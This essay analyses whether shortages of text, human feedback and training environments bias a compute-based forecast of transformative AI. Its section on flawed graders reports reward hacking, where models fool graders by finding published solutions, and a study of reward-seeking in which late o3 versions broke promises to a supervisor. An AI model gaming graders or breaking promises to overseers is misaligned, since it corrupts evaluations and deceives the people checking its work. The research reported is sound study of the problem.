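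The growth of *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text, paused after GPT-4 in 2023, and a shortage of data is one possible cause. In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that all three leading laboratories were disappointed with recent large runs (Understanding AI, *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*). In 2025, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models. Continuing the earlier trend would have meant a run of 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would take at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for months, while the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

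A 10^27 FLOP training run needs only 58 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, so public text would probably have been enough. The projected date for exhausting public text moved later at least partly because the runs that would have used it did not happen.

### Substitutes for new text

The cheapest substitute for new text is training on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over a dataset were nearly as good as the same quantity of new text, after which the benefit of each further pass shrank towards zero. Patel and Han point to later evidence that heavily filtering a dataset and then training on it dozens of times gives worse results than training on a larger, less filtered one. Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes an allowance for repetition, so a forecaster who adds the benefit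 of repetition to that figure counts it twice.

Images, audio and video could supply far more data than text, which is why Epoch AI's upper estimate is so high. Transcripts of speech should help as other text does, but the value of the rest is much less certain. Nobody has established how many tokens of video a model needs to learn as much about a subject such as law or chemistry as it learns from one token of writing on that subject. Epoch AI's range is wide largely because of this kind of uncertainty.

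Private writing is another large source. If a billion people each typed 500 words a day, they would produce about 240 trillion tokens a year, mostly in short, repetitive text. Email and messages are spread across many companies, and privacy law and customers' expectations restrict what those companies can do with them. Because the data a training run needs grows with the square root of its compute, a developer that doubled its usable data could support a run with four times the compute.

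*Synthetic data* is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Laboratories already use a lot of it. Understanding AI reports, citing SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic finished training a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus and, instead of releasing it, used it to generate data that greatly improved the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is good evidence that synthetic data can transfer ability from a large model to a small one, but weaker evidence that it can replace human text at the frontier, where there is no larger model to learn from.

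Relying on synthetic data carries risks. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The rarer parts of the original data disappeared, and the later models became useless, an effect they called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that the damage stays limited if developers add synthetic text to the original human data instead of replacing it, which is closer to what a laboratory would do. Collapse is therefore probably avoidable, but the extra text may still be less useful than new human text. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can enlarge a training set without harming the model, and they think the answer could decide whether pretraining keeps improving. They see no particular reason to expect a stall.

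Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it, as with a proof or a program. *Reinforcement learning* also relies on checked answers. In this later training stage, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success, so the stage requires tasks and graders more than text.

### Algorithms that need less data

Better algorithms could reduce the need for text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks on AI progress, but also cites a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets models learn more from each token. If so, data should not become a bottleneck.

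Whether this follows depends on how large "most" is. Suppose algorithms improve by a factor A in total. Part of the gain, a_D, works as if the developer had more data, and the rest, a_P, works as if the model had more parameters, so that A = a_D × a_P. Repeating the Chinchilla calculation with these effective quantities gives:

tokens = √(compute × a_P / (0.3 × a_D))

Algorithmic progress relieves a data shortage only if more than half of the gain, counted in orders of magnitude, improves data efficiency. If the gain is split equally between data efficiency and parameter efficiency, a training run of a given size needs as much text as before. Without any gain, a 10^29 FLOP run needs 577 trillion tokens. A tenfold gain entirely in data efficiency cuts this to 183 trillion, while the same gain entirely in parameter efficiency raises it to 1.8 quadrillion.

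The overall gain is large enough for the split to matter. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. If three-quarters of that gain was on the data side, a run of a given size would need about a fifth as much text.

Gains in compute efficiency may come more from better data than from better training recipes. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of the publicly known training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better datasets accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. The datasets grew from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked and upvoted by Reddit users to scrapes of the whole internet that a trained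 classifier had filtered for usefulness.

A forecaster who counts these dataset gains as algorithmic progress and extrapolates the total assumes that data will keep improving. Patel and Han note that "we're not generating more internet" and that developers can only improve a fixed collection so far. However, their experiments used runs millions of times smaller than those of leading laboratories, and they expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also think recipes matter more than the 3.7 figure implies, because much research on model design goes into making very large runs possible. AI systems might also speed up the work on data, since an automated researcher could test datasets against each other by itself.

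### The pretraining-loss results of November 2026

The most direct evidence on whether pretraining has hit a limit comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *pretraining loss* of its models. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). On OpenAI's test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

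In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Kaplan then published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

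If developers had run out of useful data, the loss should have levelled off as compute grew. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in 2025. But GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, reached a loss of 0.876 while smaller models of the period stayed near 0.90, so more pretraining was still lowering the loss. The fast improvement in 2026 makes it very unlikely that a shortage of data had stopped pretraining at OpenAI.

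OpenAI attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, much of the steep slope is catching up, and it should flatten when the backlog is gone. Neither explanation involves a new supply of data, but new data could still have contributed, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many tokens it used, how many of them a model wrote, or how often they were repeated in training. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

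The curve is also limited as evidence about text in general, because OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase. Laboratories can improve a model's predictions of code by adding more code to the training data, and code is among the easiest kinds of data to generate and check. The loss on code could therefore keep falling after the supply of good prose had run out.

Measurement problems could account for some of the bend in the curve. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but thezvi doubts that this explains the result. OpenAI also changed its *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer puts more text in each token, each token is harder to predict, so the chart understates progress before 2026 and exaggerates the later acceleration. This would not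 affect comparisons among recent models that share a tokenizer, including Microsoft's MAI-2, which scored 0.819 on the same test set.

Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137. So progress would have continued in 2024 and 2025 even if pretraining had stopped completely, and a forecaster can't convert a text shortage directly into a delay of the same length.

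### The size and duration of the bias

Cotra's central numbers give a rough date for when a text shortage would begin to matter. In her forecast, affordable compute grows about 1.9-fold a year, so at the Chinchilla ratio the text needed for the largest run grows by about 37% a year. Starting from 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, the largest run would need all 300 trillion tokens in about 2032. The ends of Epoch AI's interval for the stock of text give dates from 2028 to 2036. A developer that prefers 2,000 tokens per parameter would run short at once, but it could train a larger model on less text and pay more to run it.

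After 2032, the delay depends on how quickly the supply of usable text grows, counting new sources and any increase in how much models learn from each token. The table shows how many percentage points a text shortage would take off the compute route's probability, using Cotra's published curve and assuming supply is just sufficient in 2032.

| Usable data doubles every | Loss in 2036 | Loss in 2050 |
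|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years or faster | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 1 | 11 |
| 4 years | 2 | 18 |

The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured suggests which row is realistic. If it all counts as extra data, it reduces the text a run needs by a factor of the square root of 12, or about 3.5, in six years, which means data efficiency doubles every 3.3 years. Better filtering at its historical pace would not be enough by itself, so other media, private data or synthetic data would have to supply the rest, and they could easily do so or fall well short.

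The losses for 2050 are probably too high. They are based on the assumptions that a transformative model has to learn mainly from text and that a developer short of data gains nothing from more compute, although a larger model trained on the same text still improves somewhat. They also leave out Cotra's ceiling on spending. Once spending reaches that ceiling, the need for text doubles only every four or five years, so even a slowly growing supply catches up.

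A text shortage therefore makes the compute-only forecast too high, but by very little in the near term. Giving the three-year row a one-in-three chance, a reasonable estimate of the bias is a percentage point or less in 2036 and about 4 points in 2050. By 2100 it should be close to zero unless every substitute for text fails permanently, which is hard to believe. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in fewer than half a billion tokens in 30 years, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 58 trillion that a 10^27 run needs. The comparison is loose because people also learn from their senses and inherit a brain shaped by evolution, but it shows that learning to reason does not require trillions of words.

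Cotra gave datasets as one reason to expect her model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI in the very short term. For public text this now looks wrong, because there was probably enough for every training run that anyone could afford in her model until at least 2028. Her point holds better for data that doesn't exist yet, such as worked examples of expert tasks and reliable ways to grade them.

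## Human feedback and training environments

When a model learns from text, the next word always shows whether its prediction was right, but most work has no such built-in check. To train a model to treat patients or run experiments, a developer needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones and a setting in which the model can make them. A compute-only forecast leaves out the resources needed to create both.

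### How models learn from feedback

Reinforcement learning makes the steps in a model's high-scoring attempts more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the scores are based on people's ratings. Cotra described in 2020 how this could train a model to handle customer-service calls. Supervisors or customers rate transcripts of the calls, and developers use the ratings to train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict what rating a person would give. The reward model then scores the first model's answers during training, and it can score far more of them than people could read.

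A model that has to use software also needs somewhere to practise. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers. They describe a *training environment* as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. One example is a copy of the Airbnb website. A *task* in that environment consists of an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a grader. The grader may be a short program that checks the answer, or another language model that compares the attempt with a list of criteria.

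Scores carry much less information than text. A model gets more than 1,000 corrections from a 1,000-word article, one for each token, but only one from a lawyer's score on a 1,000-word legal brief it wrote.

### Why long tasks produce few scores

Cotra's effective horizon length, H, is roughly how long a model works before anyone can tell whether it did well. She told Filan that a whole ten-minute game of StarCraft counts as one data point, and so does an hour spent on a university maths problem before checking the answer.

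A data point costs F × H, the compute a model uses per subjective second multiplied by the number of seconds. With F at Cotra's 10^16 FLOP, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would produce these numbers of scores:

| Work before each score | Length | FLOP per score | Scores from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word | 1 second | 10^16 | 10 billion |
| A game of StarCraft | 10 minutes | 6 × 10^18 | 17 million |
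| A hard maths problem | 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^19 | 2.8 million |
| A week's work | 40 hours | 1.4 × 10^21 | 69,000 |
| A year's work | 2,000 hours | 7.2 × 10^22 | 1,400 |

A smaller model would get more scores from the same compute, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same.

Long tasks are also harder to finish, which makes the scores less useful. Training compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all fail. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes a 10-step task in 11% of attempts, but a 40-step task only about once in 7,500 attempts.

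Developers can reward intermediate steps, which may make the effective horizon much shorter than the task. OpenAI's system learned to play the video game Dota well with a horizon of about two minutes, though a match lasts about 20. Cotra was unsure how far this would carry over to a transformative model. In one version of her calculation, 80% of the training data goes to skills that take a second, 80% of the rest to skills that take ten seconds, and so on, which gives an average horizon of 15 minutes. If each share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer.

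### The labour arithmetic

If people scored every attempt in a training run, judging a million attempts at an hour each would take 500 person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year. If each attempt were a project that took a 40-hour week to assess, it would take 20,000 person-years. Cotra's median model learns from ten trillion examples. Judging them all at one minute each would take about 83 million person-years and, at $100 an hour, cost about $17 trillion.

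The supply of judges is tiny by comparison. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to train models, has more than 30,000 contractors who earn up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Business Insider's reporting. It had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two-thirds of that to contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. At that rate of spending, it could buy about 8 million hours a year at $100 an hour. Its contractors could judge the million one-hour attempts in about six weeks and the million week-long ones in about five years, but the ten trillion one-minute examples would take them about 20,000 years.

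Mercor is only one supplier in an industry worth at least $17 billion, according to an estimate from the data firm PitchBook quoted in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026). If all of that were a year's wages at $100 an hour, it would pay for 85,000 person-years of judging. That is enough for about four million week-long assessments, but only about a thousandth of what the ten trillion one-minute judgements would need. Developers therefore have to use human feedback sparingly, automate the judging or get feedback from other models.

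### Getting more from each judgement

A reward model lets developers reuse human judgements. Cotra expected it to help most when predicting people's approval takes far fewer parameters than doing the work. By her scaling formula, a reward model with a millionth as many parameters as the main model would need about 63,000 times fewer examples, or 160 million. At a minute each, those would take 1,300 person-years, which Mercor's workforce could supply in about four months. A network that small might learn to tell whether a customer-service answer is polite, but probably not whether a research plan is sound. Pretraining helps, because a reward model that has already learned from text needs fewer human ratings.

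Some tasks need no human judgement after someone has set them up. A program can test code, compare a number with the right answer or check a formal proof, and can do so for every attempt at almost no cost. OpenAI's o1, trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, began the current wave of this kind of training. The method has limits even in programming, because many solutions can pass the same tests and an engineer would still prefer the better-designed ones.

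For work without a right answer, developers use *rubric graders*. An expert lists what a good answer must contain, and a language model scores every attempt against that list. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of slide decks, for which a data company might hire management consultants and professional designers to write the rubric. With *AI feedback*, a model judges answers against general written principles, so nobody has to write criteria for each task. In both cases, the judging model's understanding of the work limits how accurate the scores can be.

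Reusing a rubric greatly reduces the cost per score. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a laboratory makes 64 attempts at a task each time it trains on it and uses the task five times, for a total of 320 attempts. Barber and Denain found that tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, which is roughly $0.60 to $6 per scored attempt, compared with $100 for an hour of an expert's time.

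Cotra also listed ways to shorten the horizon. A model can imitate experts, or people can immediately reward behaviour that they expect to bring good results later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a harder decision, and then train the model to produce that decision directly. These methods need people who already know which early steps lead to good results. Such people exist in established professions but often not in original research.

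### The market for environments

Laboratories buy many of their environments. SemiAnalysis reported that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them, so these purchases probably cost several million dollars in total. A good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, and exclusive rights to a task multiply its price by four or five. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

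Compute still costs more than the tasks themselves. Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task over the task's lifetime. At that rate, training on the 500,000 to 5 million tasks that a billion dollars would buy would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute. Mechanize has an interest in a high number because it sells tasks and uses the figure to argue against buying cheap ones. It also prices tokens at $15 per million, which may be more than a laboratory pays to run its own model. But Barber and Denain reach a similar conclusion by comparing Anthropic's reported budget with OpenAI's projected spending of $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

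ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, finds the opposite, with data labelling costing about 3.1 times as much as compute. The two results are compatible because ddkang counts only the compute used to train the models that laboratories released, while the $19 billion also covers experiments. A compute-based forecast prices the final training run, so for its purposes ddkang's comparison is the closer one, and a forecaster who leaves out human data could be missing most of the bill.

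Money alone doesn't guarantee a supply of good tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and controlling quality was hard. Laboratories have to make sure, for instance, that contractors aren't using language models to do the work. Another interviewee said that many environments are useless because their builders use AI to make quick, faulty copies of websites. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories now test whether purchased data improves their models and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. It also reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, and that a check of 138 of those tasks found serious problems in 59.4%. Those 138 may not be typical of the whole set, but many researchers had examined this public benchmark, and tasks that laboratories buy privately get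 less scrutiny.

### Progress where results are easy to check

If feedback limits progress, models should improve fastest on work that is easy to check. The clearest evidence for this comes from software. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates time horizons for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. At a 50% success rate, these are about 20 times longer than on the general task suite of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researcher had expected a gap of about four times and thinks that more than 100 is plausible. Time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, so the gap between easily checked work and everyday work would be 40 to 60 times.

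When a task is checkable, companies can reward success automatically during training, and a model can check its own work while doing the task. It writes tests, runs them, fixes what failed and repeats, so a mistake delays the project instead of ruining it.

The estimate is a personal judgement based on trials, a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, and results that METR and Epoch AI had not yet published. For the trials, the researcher wrote software to coordinate AI agents and set them two programming projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. After an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders to keep going, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On a hard AI research task, where good ideas mattered more, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress.

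The researcher did not name the two projects used in these trials, so nobody can repeat the tests, and the human times are estimates. The longer time horizons are for 50% reliability, and the researcher thinks they are much shorter at 90%. The figures date from March 2026, and newer models have come out since.

The 20-fold gap is also weaker evidence about training than it looks. METR must be able to score its own tasks, so both sides of the comparison are checkable work. The researcher thinks the difference is large between tasks that a model can check for itself and tasks that only its developer can check, and much smaller between developer-checkable tasks and hard-to-check ones. If so, most of the advantage comes from models correcting themselves as they work, and building more graders for training would bring only part of it to other fields.

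Judgement seems to be improving more slowly than other abilities. When the researcher tried to automate safety research, the biggest obstacle was that the AI made poor choices or treated bad results as good. Good judgement in one field also doesn't seem to carry over well to another. Even so, the researcher raised the probability that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because of progress on checkable tasks.

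### What flawed graders teach

A grader that makes mistakes trains a model to exploit them, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A model may search for a published solution, or look in a code repository's later history for the fix it is supposed to write. The problem is worst on the hardest tasks. Suppose 1% of attempts find a trick that fools the grader. If 2% of attempts succeed honestly, a third of the rewards go to the trick, but if only 0.1% do, 91% go to it.

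A model can also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one trying to do the job whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

To separate the two, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one style of Python code, the list comprehension (a compact way of writing a loop), and a developer that prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents describe the reverse. Both copies then write code, and the measure is:

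grader gap = rate of list comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the developer, and close to zero if it ignores both.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In tests using three harmless features of coding style, the gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the conflict was between the user and the developer, with no grader involved, the gap stayed small.

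They found the same pattern with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then cannot finish its task without that tool. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did. To check their measure, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its grader gap averaged 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model.

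The o3 results come from one training run, and developers give models safety training before release. The researchers also planted the beliefs, so the experiment shows how a model behaves when it has beliefs about the grader's preferences, but not how often models form such beliefs in normal use. Still, the result matters for forecasts because training with more compute against a faulty grader can produce a model that is better at satisfying the grader and no better at the work. Training scores would rise either way, so the developer would have to check the work independently to find the problem, which makes testing take longer.

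### Whether the bottleneck fades

Cotra's claim about bias holds only if obstacles like this one shrink over time. Her compute estimate includes part of the cost of long tasks, because the effective horizon length, H, multiplies the compute requirement, but it leaves out the cost of graders. Her medium-horizon anchor needs about ten trillion examples of roughly nine hours each. If a developer used each task 320 times, it would need 31 billion tasks, which would cost about $6 trillion at $200 each. By her central trends, the compute for that run would become affordable in the mid-2040s, when it would cost about $300 billion.

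Cheaper compute makes this imbalance worse. The compute to train on a task now costs roughly as much as buying an expensive task, but by the mid-2040s the compute for each of those 31 billion tasks would cost about $10. Expert labour will not become cheaper nearly as fast, so feedback would become scarcer relative to compute if people kept making the graders by hand.

Developers could avoid most of this cost. If only one example in 100 needed a purpose-built task and the rest came from text, the tasks would cost about $60 billion, a fifth as much as the compute. Cotra also imagined a population of AI agents that compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time, scored by the outcome of the competition.

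Models could also build the environments themselves. ChinaTalk suggests that a developer who waits long enough might as well have GPT-6 Astra make a slide-making environment instead of buying one. A researcher at Redwood Research is less sure that models can do this well, because it isn't easy to check whether an environment is good.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the possibility of very rapid AI progress, gives the strongest argument that the bottleneck is temporary. It expects AI systems skilled at AI research to develop learning algorithms that need no more examples than a person does. A model trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Forethought expects data to become harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can produce. It thinks this would slow progress but not stop it, because setting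 a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

This argument depends on AI first becoming good at AI research. Forethought accepts that the need for data could delay this, because what models learn through reinforcement learning still transfers poorly to other tasks. Developers might therefore have to build training environments for most parts of a researcher's job.

The delay is therefore likely to be longest for work that depends on judgement or whose results take years to appear, such as choosing research directions, running an organisation or developing drugs. Five-year drug trials run one after another can provide only two rounds of feedback between 2026 and 2036, and 14 by 2100, however much compute a developer has. Programming, mathematics and routine office work are easier to check, so they should be delayed much less. The bottleneck could even be small for TAI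 as a whole if automating such work is enough to speed up AI research.

A rough estimate is that the need for graders and environments delays the compute route by two years on average. Laboratories were discussing billion-dollar budgets for environments about a year after o1, so a much longer delay seems unlikely for work that they can make checkable by spending money. With a two-year delay, Cotra's forecast would be about 2 percentage points too high for 2036, 5 for 2050 and 1 for 2100.

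At Cotra's central trends, each tenfold cut in the horizon H brings the affordability date forward by about two and a half years, more than cancelling this delay. Cotra thought methods for cutting horizons to a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time. Her published weights don't change over time, so if those methods work, the curve is too low at later dates.

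## Other routes to transformative AI

Shorter horizons would make the large training run cheaper, but TAI may not require that run. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, Cotra thought TAI might be more likely to come from many interacting systems than from one giant model, just as the Industrial Revolution came from many interacting inventions. She forecast the single run anyway because it gives a soft upper bound on the arrival date, provided that this route, which Epoch AI calls unusually brute-force, works at some affordable size. A new method can only make TAI arrive earlier, since developers can ignore any method that is more expensive.

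The longer the period a forecast covers, the more likely researchers are to find another route within it. Suppose they have a constant 0.5% chance each year, starting now, of finding a route that needs no giant training run. The probability that they have found one is then about 5% by 2036, 11% by 2050 and 31% by 2100. With the five-year delay from the earlier worked example, a compute-only forecast is too low for a given date if this probability exceeds about 6% for 2036, 17% for 2050 or 12% for 2100. The forecast is therefore too high for 2036 and 2050 and too low for 2100, which matches the pattern Cotra described. With a 1% annual chance, the probabilities are 10%, 21% and 52%, so the forecast is too low for all three dates.

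### Many specialised systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described TAI as a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a limited job such as translating documents, designing circuits or testing software. Automated research would make new services cheap to develop, until together they could do nearly any work, although no single system could do all of it.

Cotra's formula shows why this could be cheaper. The arithmetic a model does per second grows in proportion to its parameters, and the examples it needs grow with parameters to the power 0.8, so training compute grows with parameters to the power 1.8. If N small models divide the work of one large model, and each has 1/N of its parameters, then:

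total training compute = N × (1/N)^1.8 = N^(−0.8) of the large model's

Each specialist's training run would be 1/63 the size of the generalist's, so ten specialists would cost about 16% as much as the generalist. On Cotra's central trends, someone could afford one specialist's run about four and a half years before the generalist's.

The calculation assumes that the work divides cleanly, but much of it does not. Separate systems for drafting contracts and answering patients' questions, for example, would each have to learn to understand language. Since 2020 developers have mostly trained one general model and then adapted it to particular jobs. Specialized systems have done best where a task is narrow and has its own data. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took roughly a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute and learned from a large public database of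 shapes that biologists had already measured.

Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, describes a mixed case in which some combination of AIs automates enough of science and technology to be transformative, without a "master run" that trains one model on the hardest tasks by trial and error. These models could be quite general. This case seems more likely than the pure form of Drexler's picture, because it keeps the shared learning of large models while avoiding the most expensive run.

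### Models with uneven abilities

Cotra's target was a virtual human, a model that could do a remote worker's job about as well and as cheaply. She told Filan that this would be sufficient for TAI but not quite necessary, since a model with uneven abilities that was somewhat less capable than a person overall might be enough.

Her estimate already partly accounts for this. She started from the human brain's computation, subtracted about one order of magnitude because the model would not have to match a whole person, and added about two because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Lowering her estimate again for the same reason would count that reduction twice.

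The effect of a model with uneven abilities depends on how much of the work it can't do. If AI does a share s of some work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the work goes 1/(1 − s) times faster. Automating half the work only doubles its speed, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating 90%. A model could therefore be far better than any person at half of the economy's tasks and still fall well short of Cotra's threshold of tenfold faster growth.

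Cunningham and colleagues similarly divide AI's capabilities into "narrow" ones, which help improve AI algorithms, and "broad" ones, which affect economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while the economy barely changes, and they think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests show the imbalance. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they fail most complex debugging problems.

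Uneven AI capabilities matter more for the date of TAI if the strengths include AI research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system whose only task is to raise benchmark scores, but which discovers an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. Other developers could then use the algorithm to fill the gaps in capabilities.

### More computation at run time

Compute-based forecasts count the compute used to train a model, but running the model also uses compute. More of this *run-time compute* can produce better answers without further training. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and pick the best.

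Run-time compute can replace some training compute. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI imply that a tenfold increase in run-time compute is worth roughly a three- to tenfold increase in training compute.

A developer that can afford a giant training run also has enough chips to run many copies of the model. Suppose it trains a model on 10^32 FLOP, the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, in 100 days. The same chips could then run more than a billion copies at human speed, if each needs 10^16 FLOP per second, as Cotra assumes. A developer with a tenth of the chips could train a model on 10^31 FLOP in the same time and run about 120 million copies. If each copy needs 10 to 90 times as much compute to make up for its weaker training, the developer can still run 1.3 million to 12 million. UNESCO counted about nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, so this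 could be enough to transform science, if not the whole economy. On Cotra's trends, the smaller run becomes affordable two and a half years sooner.

Developers began to exploit this on a large scale in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective counts this as one of only two clear breaks in the trends of modern AI, along with the faster growth of training runs that began around 2010, which Cotra had already taken into account. Time horizons began to lengthen faster after 2024. The retrospective concludes that the 2024 break was probably too small to explain much of Cotra's error, because her forecast spans about twelve orders of magnitude.

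o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although the two models have almost the same pretraining loss, which gives a rough idea of how much run-time compute can add. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time its effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, so the gap is equivalent to about a 30-fold increase in effective compute, or one and a half orders of magnitude. That is a modest part of twelve orders of magnitude, but it amounts to nearly four years of progress on Cotra's trends, or about a year and a half at the faster pace that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Not all of the gap comes from run-time compute, because o3 also had much more reinforcement learning. The two effects are hard to separate when that training teaches a model to use the extra time well.

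As a second check, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress of 3 times a year for pretraining alone, and of 3.5 and 10 times a year for all stages together. The later stages, which include run-time reasoning, therefore added a factor of between 1.2 and 3.3 a year. At the top of that range, they contributed about as much as pretraining. A forecaster whose trend for algorithms covers every stage has already counted this gain and should not add it again.

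### New learning methods

A new way of learning could reduce the compute requirement far more than any of these changes. By Cotra's central estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training, completed by 2023, at about 20 times that. A method that learned as efficiently as a human brain would therefore need no more compute than is already available, and its arrival would depend only on when somebody thought of it.

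Cotra's lifetime anchor covers this possibility, but she gave it a weight of only 5%. She told Filan that it would take a real break from how machine learning works, since models had always needed longer than people to learn a task. Some people had argued to her that a model might learn the basics and then teach itself more efficiently than the usual training algorithm, but she did not find this convincing.

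Yudkowsky thought that new methods deserved much more weight. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, will not produce TAI until the 2050s, researchers have three decades to find a better method, and many people will be trying. Whoever builds human-level AI around 2040 would get there by "some route that you don't know how to take". On this argument, TAI should come before Cotra's median whether deep learning succeeds quickly or slowly.

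Cotra's model does allow for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky said its allowance implies that someone using only the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, which DeepMind developed a decade later. In 2006, however, researchers were only just learning to train networks of more than a few layers, and more compute would not have made up for the missing ideas.

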